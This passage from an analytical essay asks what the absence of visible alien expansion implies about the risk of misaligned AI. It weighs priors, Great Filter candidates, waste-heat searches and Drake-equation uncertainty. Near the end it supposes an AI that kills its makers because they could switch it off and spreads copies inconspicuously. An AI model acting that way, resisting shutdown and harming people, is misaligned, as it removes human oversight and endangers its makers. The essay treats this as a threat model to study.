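Even a small p can matter a great deal. Under the uniform prior, the probability that a hundred civilizations would all fail to expand is only about 0.11%. Suppose we give a 1% chance that expansion is always invisible to us for some reason we have not understood. After a hundred civilizations and an empty sky, that chance rises to 90%, and m has fallen only from 0.20 to 0.18. Sandberg and colleagues judge that systematic failure would not upset their conclusions unless it were very likely to begin with. That is reasonable in their model, which gives a probability of about one half, before any search, that we are alone in the galaxy, so an empty sky is not very surprising. But if we assume that there were many civilizations, an empty sky is so surprising that even an unlikely explanation is worth taking seriously.

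To apply the result to ourselves, we also have to treat our civilization as one more draw from the urn. Verendel and Häggström state this condition explicitly, saying that their results bear on our prospects if we accept the average success rate as a guide to our own. If we have good reason to think we build AI differently from other civilizations, we should move only part of the way from the first row of the table towards the row for n. Someone who thought we had nothing in common with them would stay in the first row.

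## If civilizations are common, which explanations gain

Suppose many human-stage civilizations came before us, close enough for us to see any that expanded. We see none, so the probability we had given to expansion has to go to other outcomes. In the five-share table, it went equally to quiet AI failure, non-AI catastrophe and staying at home, because the prior treated those three alike. Someone with firmer opinions about AI would divide it differently.

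### Less AI risk or less expansion

Let t be the chance that a civilization suffers an AI catastrophe of any kind, and r the chance that the AI then expands. The chance of expansionary misaligned AI is then m = tr, and the chance of quiet AI failure is u = t(1 − r). If we ignore aligned expansion, the probability that ten civilizations all stay silent is (1 − tr)¹⁰.

Someone might be certain that every AI that displaces its makers expands (r = 1), but have no idea how often AI displaces its makers, so that all values of t are equally likely. Ten silent civilizations then lower the average value of t from 0.50 to 1/12, or about 0.083. Someone else might be certain that AI displaces its makers in half of all civilizations (t = 0.5), but have no idea how often it then expands. In that case t stays at 0.5, and the average value of r falls from 0.50 to about 0.17. The table also includes a person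 who has no idea about either.

| Belief before the silence | t | r | m | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that r = 1, unsure of t | 0.50 → 0.083 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.083 | 0 → 0 |
| Certain that t = 0.5, unsure of r | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.083 | 0.25 → 0.42 |
| Unsure of both | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.058 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The people in the top two rows end up agreeing that about 8% of civilizations yield expansionary misaligned AI, but one now thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely and the other still thinks it is as likely as not. More silence would not resolve this disagreement. Someone unsure of both t and r still puts t at 0.19 after a hundred silent civilizations and at 0.07 after a million. (In the bottom row, m is less than 0.30 × 0.30 because, after the silence, a high t is plausible only with a low r.)

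People's reasons for fearing AI also have implications for r. One common reason is that more matter and energy help with almost any goal. This applies to the next star as much as to the home planet, so anyone who relies on it is close to the top row and, if civilizations are common, has to lower their estimate of AI risk a lot. Someone who mainly fears that armies will give unreliable AI systems control of their weapons is closer to the middle row, and can keep their estimate by accepting that such AI rarely spreads to other stars.

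### A filter must stop almost everyone

A danger can be quite likely to kill us and still be a poor explanation of the silence. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, points out that a Great Filter must destroy virtually all advanced civilizations, which rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes because some civilizations would escape them by luck. He thinks a technology would be a better candidate if nearly every civilization discovered it and the discovery was nearly always fatal. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, rejects global warming and nuclear war on the same grounds. He thinks unfriendly AI might fit in theory, but finds it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilization would succumb to it.

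The test gets stricter as the number of civilizations grows. For silence to be at least as likely as not, the filter needs about a 93% chance of stopping each civilization if there were ten, 99.3% if there were a hundred, and 99.99993% if there were a million.

These percentages apply to all the obstacles together. If a civilization faces six dangers in succession, and each stops nine civilizations in ten, only one in a million gets through. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, similarly suggested in the comments on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016) that perhaps a hundred dangers arrive within a short time and make each other worse. For example, a civilization might need safe AI quickly to defend itself against engineered diseases, but making the AI safe might take a long time.

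James Miller objected that some planets would have a single ruler who could ban any research that looked dangerous. He thought Turchin was probably right if fewer than 100 civilizations had died in our galaxy. If the number was above 10,000, he would look for something that nearly every civilization does without fearing it. His example was a quirk of physics that makes building a radio destroy the planet. AI fits this description badly, because many people already fear it and other species might too. Raiden replied that they might build it anyway if a very persuasive proof of its safety had a well-hidden flaw.

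### Why shared causes gain the most

The chance of silence shrinks quickly as the number of civilizations grows. If each has, say, a 27% chance of leaving nothing for us to see, the chance that n of them are all silent is 0.27ⁿ. That is 7% for two civilizations, 0.14% for five, and about two in a million for ten.

The result changes if 27% is only an average. Applying a function to an average can give a different answer from averaging the function's outputs (Jensen's inequality), so the result can be higher or lower, depending on what varies.

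- Civilizations may have different chances of silence that we know. Suppose that five of the ten have a 7% chance and the other five a 47% chance, which still averages 27%. The chance that all ten are silent is then 0.07⁵ × 0.47⁵, or about four in a hundred million. This is some fifty times lower than before, because a product of unequal numbers is smaller than the product we get by replacing each with their average.
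- We may instead be unsure about one chance that all civilizations share. Suppose that it is equally likely to be 7% for everybody or 47% for everybody. The chance of ten silent civilizations is then the average of 0.07¹⁰ and 0.47¹⁰, or about 0.026%. This is more than a hundred times higher than before.

Most of our uncertainty about other civilizations is of the shared kind. We can't watch civilizations and count the quiet ones, so a figure like 27% mostly reflects our doubt about how AI, physics and societies work, and the answers would be much the same everywhere. In the extreme case, there is a 27% chance that all civilizations are silent and a 73% chance that none are. The probability of silence is then 27% however many civilizations there were, so 0.27ⁿ greatly overstates how surprising the silence is.

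For the same reason, the probability taken from expansion can go to a danger that seemed unlikely. If you are 99% sure that ordinary dangers such as war stop nine civilizations in ten, and give the remaining 1% to some obscure cause that stops 9,999 in 10,000, then after a hundred silent civilizations the obscure cause has a probability of 99.7%. An explanation gains a lot if it could hold nearly everywhere, even when we have little reason to think that it does.

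The main candidates differ in what could make them hold everywhere, and in what a single exception would look like.

| Explanation | Share that gains | Why it might hold everywhere | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dies with its makers | u | Nearly everyone builds AI, and early versions are unstable | One working probe launched in time |
| AI stays at home | u, or h if the makers survive | Capable AIs might reason alike | One AI that wants a backup elsewhere |
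| Engineered pandemic | x | Every evolved species has some form of heredity | One civilization that leaves early |
| War | x | Rivalry may be common | One united planet |
| Choosing not to expand | h | Growth has physical limits | One group that leaves |
| Interstellar travel is infeasible | u, x and h | Physics is the same everywhere | Nothing |

### AI that dies with its makers

Raiden's post suggests how AI could destroy civilizations without leaving anything that expands. An AI might have goals that contradict each other, change whenever it examines them, or stop making sense once it learns more about the world. Most such systems would crash. But developers would keep making them more stable, and on the way might build one capable enough to become very powerful but still unstable enough to destroy itself along with its makers. Raiden thinks this could happen to almost any civilization,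 because AI is a natural step in technological progress and is easy to get wrong, whereas not every species threatens itself with nuclear weapons.

Turchin objected that an AI could launch self-copying probes before it broke down. The probes could be simple machines that never change their own goals, so whatever made the AI break down would not affect them, and they would keep spreading after it was gone. Some of the AI's makers might also survive and travel to the stars without AI. Even machines too crude for interstellar flight might drift from comet to comet and fill the galaxy in about a billion years.

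Raiden had three replies. Most AIs would lead the expansion themselves and so have no use for simple probes. An increasingly unstable AI would acquire destructive technologies well before it could build an interstellar probe. And a probe clever enough to colonize other systems could break down in the same way as the AI that built it.

The reply about the order of technologies is the most convincing. We have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and still cannot build anything that copies itself in space. An AI that caused a catastrophe in the next few years would probably depend on power stations and chip factories that need people. The claim that probes must be intelligent is weaker, since bacteria copy themselves and spread without intelligence.

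Turchin also argued that a solution must work in every case, and that 100,000 AIs were unlikely to all fail before launching a probe. Raiden replied that a solution need only work often enough to make what we see unsurprising, and would not be too surprised if all 100,000 had failed. Raiden's logic is right, but for an even chance of silence from 100,000 AIs, each can have only about a seven-in-a-million chance of launching a successful probe. That would be believable if AI nearly always killed its makers within a few years of becoming dangerous, but not if some AIs lasted for centuries before failing.

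### AI that stays at home

To explain the silence, an AI that survives its makers, or governs alongside them, must decline to expand for as long as it lasts. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that an AI would do so. In Popov's view, civilizations will become too complex for their members to run and will leave more of their large decisions to AI. If the motives for settling the galaxy are mainly prestige and romance, a rational AI will see no point in it. The makers may be unharmed, in which case the probability goes to h and the silence is no reason to fear AI more.

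Ivliev accepts that an AI might not care about prestige, but argues that it would still want backups. Let p be the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy everything in one planetary system, V the value the AI places on surviving it, and c the value the AI gives up to keep copies elsewhere, measured on the same scale. Keeping copies is worthwhile if pV > c.

Sending a probe to another star appears to take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the sunlight falling on one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so a civilization could send a probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each probe could build a few more on arrival, probes could spread across the galaxy in roughly ten million years.

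The inequality is less decisive than it looks, because expansion has drawbacks besides the energy it uses. An AI with a copy ten light-years away would wait twenty years for a reply to any message, and the copy might develop different goals and become a rival. An AI that feared a rival more than a local disaster would stay at home. Ivliev suggests that AIs would limit how far their probes could replicate, but such limits can fail.

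Still, Popov's explanation requires almost every AI to decide against expanding, while Ivliev's requires only a few to decide in favour. AIs built by different species for different purposes would probably have different goals, and those that expanded would come to outnumber those that did not. Popov's explanation therefore works only if there is an argument against expanding that nearly any capable mind would accept, whatever its goals. We cannot rule out such an argument, but nobody has found a convincing one. Garrett's proposal also requires one, unless the AI does not outlive its makers.

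### Pandemics, war and falling populations

A pandemic that kills everyone explains the silence better than AI does in one respect, because it leaves behind nothing that could build a probe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) argues that nearly every civilization would face this danger. Evolution requires passing information from one generation to the next, and no process does this perfectly. Every intelligent species will therefore have genetic diseases and want to cure them, and the knowledge needed to cure them can also be used to cause them.

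In his model, E people are able to end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilization survives y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey),

and half of all civilizations are gone after about 0.7/(EP) years. To get an idea of E, Sotos counted the authors of papers on genetic techniques, and found almost 180,000 with at least five publications in eight years. He then considers a future with a million capable people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using a fatal weapon. Half of civilizations would be gone after 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ would be left. That is a strong enough filter for the whole visible universe.

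But this explanation works only if civilizations stay on their planets for tens of thousands of years after they develop biotechnology. Ivliev guesses, without much confidence, that we are 50 to 200 years from having AI-run industry in space that could launch interstellar probes. With Sotos's numbers, 82% of civilizations would survive for 200 years. For only one in 10²⁴ to survive that long, half of the remaining civilizations would have to die every two and a half years.

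The model also gives every civilization the same level of danger. If just one in a million were a hundred times safer, more than one in two million would survive the 56,000 years. Sotos says that letting P vary around its average can only make survival less likely. By Jensen's inequality, that is true when P varies between people within a civilization, since one person who is certain to use the weapon can end it. But the same inequality means that more civilizations survive when P varies between them, because the safest ones make up nearly all the survivors.

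War is a weaker explanation by this test, because some planets might be united and some wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom notes that a civilization on an older planet could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a slower non-AI filter in which intelligent species invent contraception, their populations shrink exponentially, and they eventually die out. For humans, he expects the danger of extinction to arise some time after 2500. This leaves several centuries to launch a probe, and any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population. Dougan also infers from the silence that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. But a machine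 needn't be conscious to mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself, so the silence is no evidence about machine consciousness in particular.

### Choosing to stay and being unable to leave

Civilizations might also survive and not want to expand. Wilman and colleagues describe a physical reason that would apply to all of them. If our energy use kept growing by 2.6% a year, the waste heat alone would begin to warm the planet by 2250, so a civilization that lasts may have to stop growing. This could explain why nobody covers a planet in power stations, but it would not rule out probes, because launching one of Ivliev's probes a year would take very little of a civilization's energy.

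Wilman and colleagues also discuss the idea that civilizations that grow exponentially across the galaxy overreach and collapse before anyone detects them. This would require settlements many light-years apart to all fail, even though at such distances a disaster in one need not affect the others.

Hanson expected some of our descendants to leave even if most were content at home, feared competition from colonists or wanted to preserve the universe in its natural state. Bostrom adds that a civilization content to stay home can later decide to expand. If the chance of that were only one in a thousand in any million years, 63% of such civilizations would have started to expand within a billion years. Staying at home is a good explanation only if something, such as a permanent world government, enforces the choice in nearly every civilization.

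The idea that interstellar travel is infeasible passes the test easily. If nobody can travel between the stars, the silence is certain however many civilizations there were. But we have little independent reason to believe that such travel is infeasible. Bostrom warns against calling any technology impossible unless it conflicts with a hard physical constraint, and no known law rules out a small, slow probe. Building a factory that copies itself on arrival is still the harder problem. NASA studied one for the Moon as early as 1982, but no one has built one. Ivliev thinks that partial copying, with spare parts and local repairs, would be enough.

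Even a small probability that travel is infeasible changes what we can infer about AI from the silence. Suppose someone who was certain that r = 1 now gives a 5% chance that no machine can cross between stars. Ten silent civilizations raise that chance to 37%, and t falls to 0.24 instead of 0.083. A hundred raise it to 84%, and t is then 0.42, close to the original 0.50. Beyond a certain point, more silence makes this person more worried about AI again, because it seems increasingly likely that the AIs that destroyed their makers had no way of leaving.

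## How much silence we have observed

If AIs do leave their home systems, the silence is evidence about them only to the extent that we would have noticed. In the formula exp(−Lds), the factor d is the chance that we would have detected a given expansion. We would detect one only if it changed stars or galaxies in a way that shows from far away, we had looked in the right place with the right instrument, and we could tell the result from something natural. If the chances of these are 50%, 10% and 20%, d is 1%.

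When d is that small, silence lowers m much less, even if civilizations are common. In the five-share example with an average of a hundred civilizations in range, silence lowers m from 0.20 to about 0.01 if detection is certain, but only to 0.18 if d is 1%. Olson and Ord leave open how large d is for the astronomical data we already have.

### Searches for waste heat

The most direct way to look for an AI that has filled a galaxy is to look for its heat. Whatever a machine does with starlight, it must eventually radiate the energy away, mostly in the mid-infrared if the machine is at around room temperature. A galaxy full of solar collectors would therefore be dimmer than usual in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

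The best-known search used WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, found no galaxy in which machinery could be using more than 85% of the starlight. They expected closer study of their fifty strongest candidates to lower the limit to 50%. These limits are loose because dust heated by stars also glows in the infrared.

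The newest search, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026), accounts for dust by modelling each galaxy's light from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. The visible and ultraviolet light shows roughly how much dust there is and how warm it should be, so any extra heat stands out. The team tested the method by adding simulated swarms of collectors to real data from 129 galaxies. In elliptical galaxies, which are mostly old and contain little dust, it found half of the swarms that used 4–5% of the starlight. In spirals like ours, swarms had to use about 20% to be found as often. The team found no swarms in the original data, and concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host one that uses a quarter of the starlight. For swarms that use 5%, the limit is 14.6%.

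Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, covered many more galaxies with a simpler method. They treated all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on its waste heat. For a typical galaxy, the limit was 1.7–2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies give off waste heat at about 300 kelvin (27 °C) equal to 21% or more of that starlight.

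That second conclusion is too strong. It rests on about 18,600 galaxies whose total mid-infrared output is below the threshold, so none of them could be a host. About a thousand brighter galaxies in the final sample remain possible hosts. So do the galaxies that the team removed beforehand because their colours suggested a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, since a host might have the same colours. It is safer to say that at least 83% of the roughly 22,400 galaxies the team started with are not hosts, and most of the others are presumably just dusty.

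Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, looked for a more extreme case, a completely enclosed galaxy. Its outer surface would be barely warmer than the background radiation of space, because engines are most efficient when they release their waste heat at a low temperature. Such a galaxy would be a bright microwave source, but none of the 100-gigahertz sources in the Planck satellite's catalogue has the right spectrum. According to Curtis and colleagues, this result covers roughly three million galaxies.

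These searches don't need to catch an expansion in progress. Even slow settlers would cross a galaxy in a small fraction of its age, so Curtis and colleagues expect nearly every galaxy to be either untouched or fully settled.

An AI could fill a galaxy and still escape all of these searches. The limits from Curtis and colleagues apply only to machinery warmer than 100 kelvin, and Lacki's only to galaxies that are completely enclosed, so neither rules out a very cold swarm around half of a galaxy's stars. An AI that wanted its energy supply to last might also prefer small, dim stars, which are far more numerous and longer-lived than bright ones but produce little of a galaxy's light. Even 4% of a galaxy's starlight is a huge amount of energy. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer using their method in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. That astronomer could confidently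 detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years of the Sun.

### Expanding spheres

An AI that can cross a galaxy may also be able to travel between galaxies. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, models civilizations that spread in all directions at a constant speed and change every galaxy they reach. We can see such an expansion only if it started early enough for its light to have reached us, but late enough that the expansion itself has not. In all 27 of Olson's scenarios, the nearest visible expansion typically covers about 1% of the sky (give or take a factor of ten), or about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. But to find it, we would probably have to study galaxies around a billion light-years away, whereas half of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues used are closer than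 about 280 million light-years.

The window gets narrower as the speed of expansion rises. For any past moment, the places from which light leaving then could have reached us by now fill a sphere around us, and the places from which an expansion starting then could have reached us fill a smaller sphere. If the expansion moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, the smaller sphere has v times the radius and therefore v³ times the volume. This ratio is the same for every moment, so it also holds for our whole past light cone.

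Let A be the expected number of expansions that began in our past light cone. On average, Av³ of them would have reached us by now, and A(1 − v³) would be visible but still on their way. If expansions begin at random and independently,

P(our location is still unoccupied) = exp(−Av³)

P(a complete survey finds nothing) = exp(−A(1 − v³)).

For an incomplete survey, Olson and Ord multiply the exponent in the second formula by the fraction of visible expansions that the survey would catch. With a complete survey and A = 3, the formulas give:

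| Speed (v) | Expected visible expansions | Chance of seeing none | Chance of being unoccupied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 5.0% | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 7.2% | 68.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 44% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 91% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The last column is constant because v cancels when we multiply the two probabilities:

exp(−Av³) × exp(−A(1 − v³)) = exp(−A).

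Any expansion that began in our past light cone would have either reached us or become visible, and we observe neither. Fast expansion therefore leaves us without evidence only if we ignore the fact that nobody has overrun us.

### Whether it counts that nobody has overrun us

Many people are inclined not to count the silence as evidence. Scott Aaronson, discussing Hanson's ideas in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, points out that expansion at nearly the speed of light gives almost no warning. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* took this further, arguing that only life on planets that nobody has taken apart can wonder about the silence, so everyone who wonders is outside every expansion. If expansion is nearly as fast as light, almost everyone outside an expansion is also too far away to have seen it. A young civilization should then expect an empty sky however common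 other civilizations are. Another commenter compared Lewis's argument to ruling out giant asteroids as the filter because none has wiped us out.

Someone replied that colonization would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave of it would have. If fast expansion were common, colonizers would have claimed most places long ago, and few civilizations could still arise under an empty sky this late in the universe's history. They added that this holds whether we count the observers who see what we see or calculate their share of all observers. The first commenter partly conceded the point. If fast expansion were common, most young civilizations should appear early, but we seem to have appeared late.

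The reply is more convincing. A patient who wakes up after an operation can infer that it probably doesn't kill 9,999 patients in 10,000, even though she could never have observed her own death. The parallel is imperfect because the patient existed before the operation, whereas no people existed until Earth had been left alone long enough for them to evolve. Whether this difference matters depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Olson and Ord use a rule that counts our being here in unoccupied space as evidence.

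Someone who rejects the parallel still has to explain our timing. In Olson's 2015 model, we are a random draw from all the civilizations that ever arise in unoccupied galaxies. If nobody expands, we arrived slightly earlier than average. More expanders would leave fewer places for later civilizations to arise, which would make our arrival later relative to the others. A hypothesis is therefore unlikely on this view too if it has so many expanders that we would be among the very last to appear.

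The objection also requires extreme speeds if expansions are numerous. Even setting aside that we have not been overrun, a complete survey should find something unless 1 − v³ is smaller than about 1/A. With a thousand expansions, v would have to be above 99.97% of the speed of light. With a million, v would have to be within about one part in three million of light speed. The commenters disagreed about whether this is possible. One suggested launching a microscopic seed at 99.9% of light speed but did not know how to slow it down on arrival. Another expected the thin matter in space to destroy any ordinary probe at such speeds, and hoped machines made of light would work instead.

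Real surveys are far from complete, which makes the dispute more important. Suppose we had checked every galaxy within 300 million light-years and recognised every settled one. The table shows what share of the expansions in our past light cone would have reached us or appeared in that search. For simplicity, it assumes that space itself does not expand and that expansions have begun at a constant rate over the past five billion years.

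| Speed (v) | Already here | Visible within 300 million light-years | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 84.2% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 2.0% | 25.1% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

If we ignore the fact that we haven't been overrun, d is the middle column, which stays below 4% at any speed. If we count it, d is the sum of the first two columns. At 90% of light speed, counting it raises d from 2% to 75%. At 10% of light speed, d is below 1% either way, and only a much deeper search could raise it. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, makes the same distinction between our past light cone and the smaller "past saturation cone" inside it, from which an expansion would already have reached us.

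### Expansion that hardly shows

These figures assume that an expanding AI takes over whatever it reaches. Ivliev expects much less conspicuous small probes that hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely, use little local material and keep away from living worlds. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Even if a billion probes each used a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, their combined heat would be more than 10¹⁷ times too faint for Curtis and colleagues to detect. Such an expansion would not have prevented us from evolving, so the formula for being unoccupied doesn't apply to it.

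The remaining evidence comes from the solar system and its surroundings. Ivliev argues that a single old civilization within reach should have left some devices there, so their apparent absence is informative even if expansion is quiet. He concludes that probably no such civilization arose close enough to reach us. This is reasonable, but the evidence is still weak because, as Ivliev says, searches for artefacts are underdeveloped. He recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, where small dead machines could last a very long time.

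It also seems unlikely that every expansion would stay inconspicuous. Ivliev's limits on copying would have to hold for as long as the probes last. If each of a billion probes had a one in a hundred million chance of escaping its limits, about ten would escape, and each could start a conspicuous expansion.

Quiet expansion makes m hard to distinguish from u. An AI might kill its makers because they could switch it off, run one modest data centre, and send copies of itself to a dozen stars as insurance. It would count as expansionary misaligned AI because it spreads through space, but from a distance it would look like a quiet AI failure. The silence is evidence only against the conspicuous part of m, so the probability it removes from that part can go to inconspicuous misaligned AI as well as to u, x and h.

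How much this weakens the update depends on whether civilizations share the tendency to be inconspicuous. In the five-share example with exactly a hundred silent civilizations, m falls from 0.20 to 0.0095 if every expansion is visible. If we knew that each expansion independently had a 50% chance of being inconspicuous, m would still fall to about 0.019. But if we thought there was a 50% chance that all of them were inconspicuous, for instance because any capable AI would see the same advantages in being inconspicuous, m would stay at almost exactly 0.20.

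Ivliev's account also gives a reason why aligned expansion might be harder to see than misaligned expansion. The motives he gives for expanding quietly include preserving life, keeping archives and studying living planets without disturbing them, and a civilization that still controlled its AI could easily have the same motives. The silence would then be stronger evidence against an AI that wanted as much computing hardware as possible than against aligned expansion. It would be hardly any evidence against a misaligned AI that wanted only a few backups.

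## If civilizations are rare, and the average of the two cases

These updates assume that there were earlier civilizations whose machines we might have seen. Suppose instead that the expected number in range, L, is 0.01. Silence then has a probability of 99% if every civilization expands and 100% if none does. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses about AI is therefore at most about 1.01, and in the five-share example m falls only from 0.2000 to 0.1998. The other shares hardly move either, because the silence can change them only through a and m.

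In Lewis's googol example from *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, where AI kills nine civilizations in ten, L is only about 10⁻⁷⁸. Someone in that universe who put the risk from AI at 90% would be right, and looking at the sky would give them no reason to lower that estimate.

Civilizations can be this rare even though we exist, because one civilization doesn't imply a second. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) uses the Poisson distribution to argue that if life is rare enough, a universe that contains life probably contains exactly one origin of it. The same arithmetic applies to civilizations. If the expected number is 0.01 and there is at least one, the chance of another is about 0.5%.

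How rare civilizations must be depends on how far their machines can travel. If no machine can leave its galaxy, an absence of earlier civilizations in the Milky Way is enough to explain why nobody has reached us. If machines can cross between galaxies, civilizations must be much rarer. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models expansions that start at random, spread at a constant speed and permanently transform every galaxy they reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, about one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. So if two in five civilizations expand, and their machines can travel between galaxies at a tenth of light speed, there must be fewer than about one civilization per 400,000 galaxies for our untouched surroundings to be unsurprising.

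### How likely it is that we have no predecessors

Sandberg and colleagues argue that such emptiness would be unsurprising. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilization stays detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor, which amounts to claiming certainty about all of them.

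In a toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we set every factor to its average, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. We would then expect a hundred civilizations among 100 billion stars, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time. A few low draws can make the product tiny, and high draws can compensate only so much because no factor can exceed twice its average.

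For the real equation, they chose these ranges:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Origins of life per habitable planet | median 1, standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| Fraction of living planets with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
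| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The enormous spread for the origin of life reflects how little anyone knows about it. The volume of suitable chemical mixture on a young planet could vary by 20 orders of magnitude, and the rate at which life starts in a given volume is far more uncertain. The average is 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that the expected number in the galaxy is below one, and a 38% chance that it is so low that we are alone in the observable universe. Drawing each factor from previously published estimates instead lowers these probabilities to 30% and 10%.

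Those figures don't take the silence into account. Doing so raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%. Finding nothing in a radio search of a thousand stars barely changes the chance, and the highest figure comes from the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy. The silence mainly affects the estimate of how often life starts, lowering its median by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by at most a little more than half. Sandberg and colleagues therefore regard the silence as very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. They add that this would change if our uncertainty about the steps behind us covered less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable were radically uncertain.

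Their model estimates how many civilizations are detectable at the same time. We need the number that have ever existed, because an AI that expanded a billion years ago would matter even if its makers had lasted only a century. If we drop the lifetime of civilizations from the model and count every civilization over ten billion years, the chance that the expected number in the galaxy is below one falls from 52% to about 44%. Almost all of that 44% comes from uncertainty about how easily life starts. If it starts easily, the model gives a thousand human-stage civilizations in the galaxy even with every other factor at its lowest value. There is only about a 2% chance that the expected number lies between one and a thousand, so the galaxy has probably produced either a great many civilizations or none besides ours.

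Kipping and Geraint Lewis (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which you drop an unknown compound into many beakers of water. You should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because an even split would require the conditions in the room to be right at the threshold for dissolving. In their model, the share of places that civilizations occupy depends on how fast new ones appear compared with how fast old ones disappear. If that ratio could fall anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the share is probably close to zero or close to one. But a share close to zero could still mean a great many civilizations. If one planet in a million were occupied, a galaxy with 100 billion planets would have 100,000 occupied planets.

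Biologists have not settled how likely life and intelligence are to evolve. Life appeared early on Earth, but Brewer, Lewis and Goodman conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) that it could still be extremely rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the common argument that evolution had to pass several very improbable steps to produce humans, and proposes that something like us was more predictable. If so, the later steps are more likely than many people think, but the origin of life may still be improbable. Sandberg and colleagues get a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy even when they set every factor except the origin of life to its most optimistic published value.

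Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, challenge their result by counting humanity as a data point. They reject any version of the equation that makes even one civilization in the observable universe very unlikely. In their rerun of the model, this lowers the chance that the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below one from 26% to 2.4%. For the galaxy, it lowers the chance only from 48% to 32%. (Their 26% is lower than the original 38%, probably because they used a narrower spread for the origin of life, 50 units on a natural logarithmic scale, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude.) We could still be alone even if the expected number is above one. If it is exactly one, Baak and Snoek put the chance that another civilization exists at 42%. Their method relies on the argument that our own existence is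 evidence about how easily life starts. Whitmire (2025) defends this argument in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, but many philosophers and astronomers reject it.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate the probability that we would have received a signal by now. The median is below 42% over a wide range of assumptions, and below 6% if other planets, like Earth, need about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age. So the lack of signals gives us little reason to think that civilizations are rare. The lack of settlers is better evidence, since they would have had billions of years to arrive.

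### How much depends on the prior

Verendel and Häggström applied their uniform and log-uniform priors separately to each of the three chances in their model (simple life, a human-stage civilization and visible expansion). They also tried a log-uniform prior that makes all three chances equal, on the idea that a universe may be generally good or bad at producing complexity. With 10²² planets, the expected chance that a human-stage civilization expands is as follows.

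| Prior | Before the silence | After the silence | If we also found simple life elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Log-uniform | 0.0043 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| Log-uniform, all three equal | 0.0043 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Under the log-uniform prior, civilizations are so rare that an empty sky was almost certain whether or not they expand, so seeing one lowers the expected chance of expansion by only about 2%. Under the uniform prior, civilizations are usually common, and the same observation lowers that chance by more than 90%.

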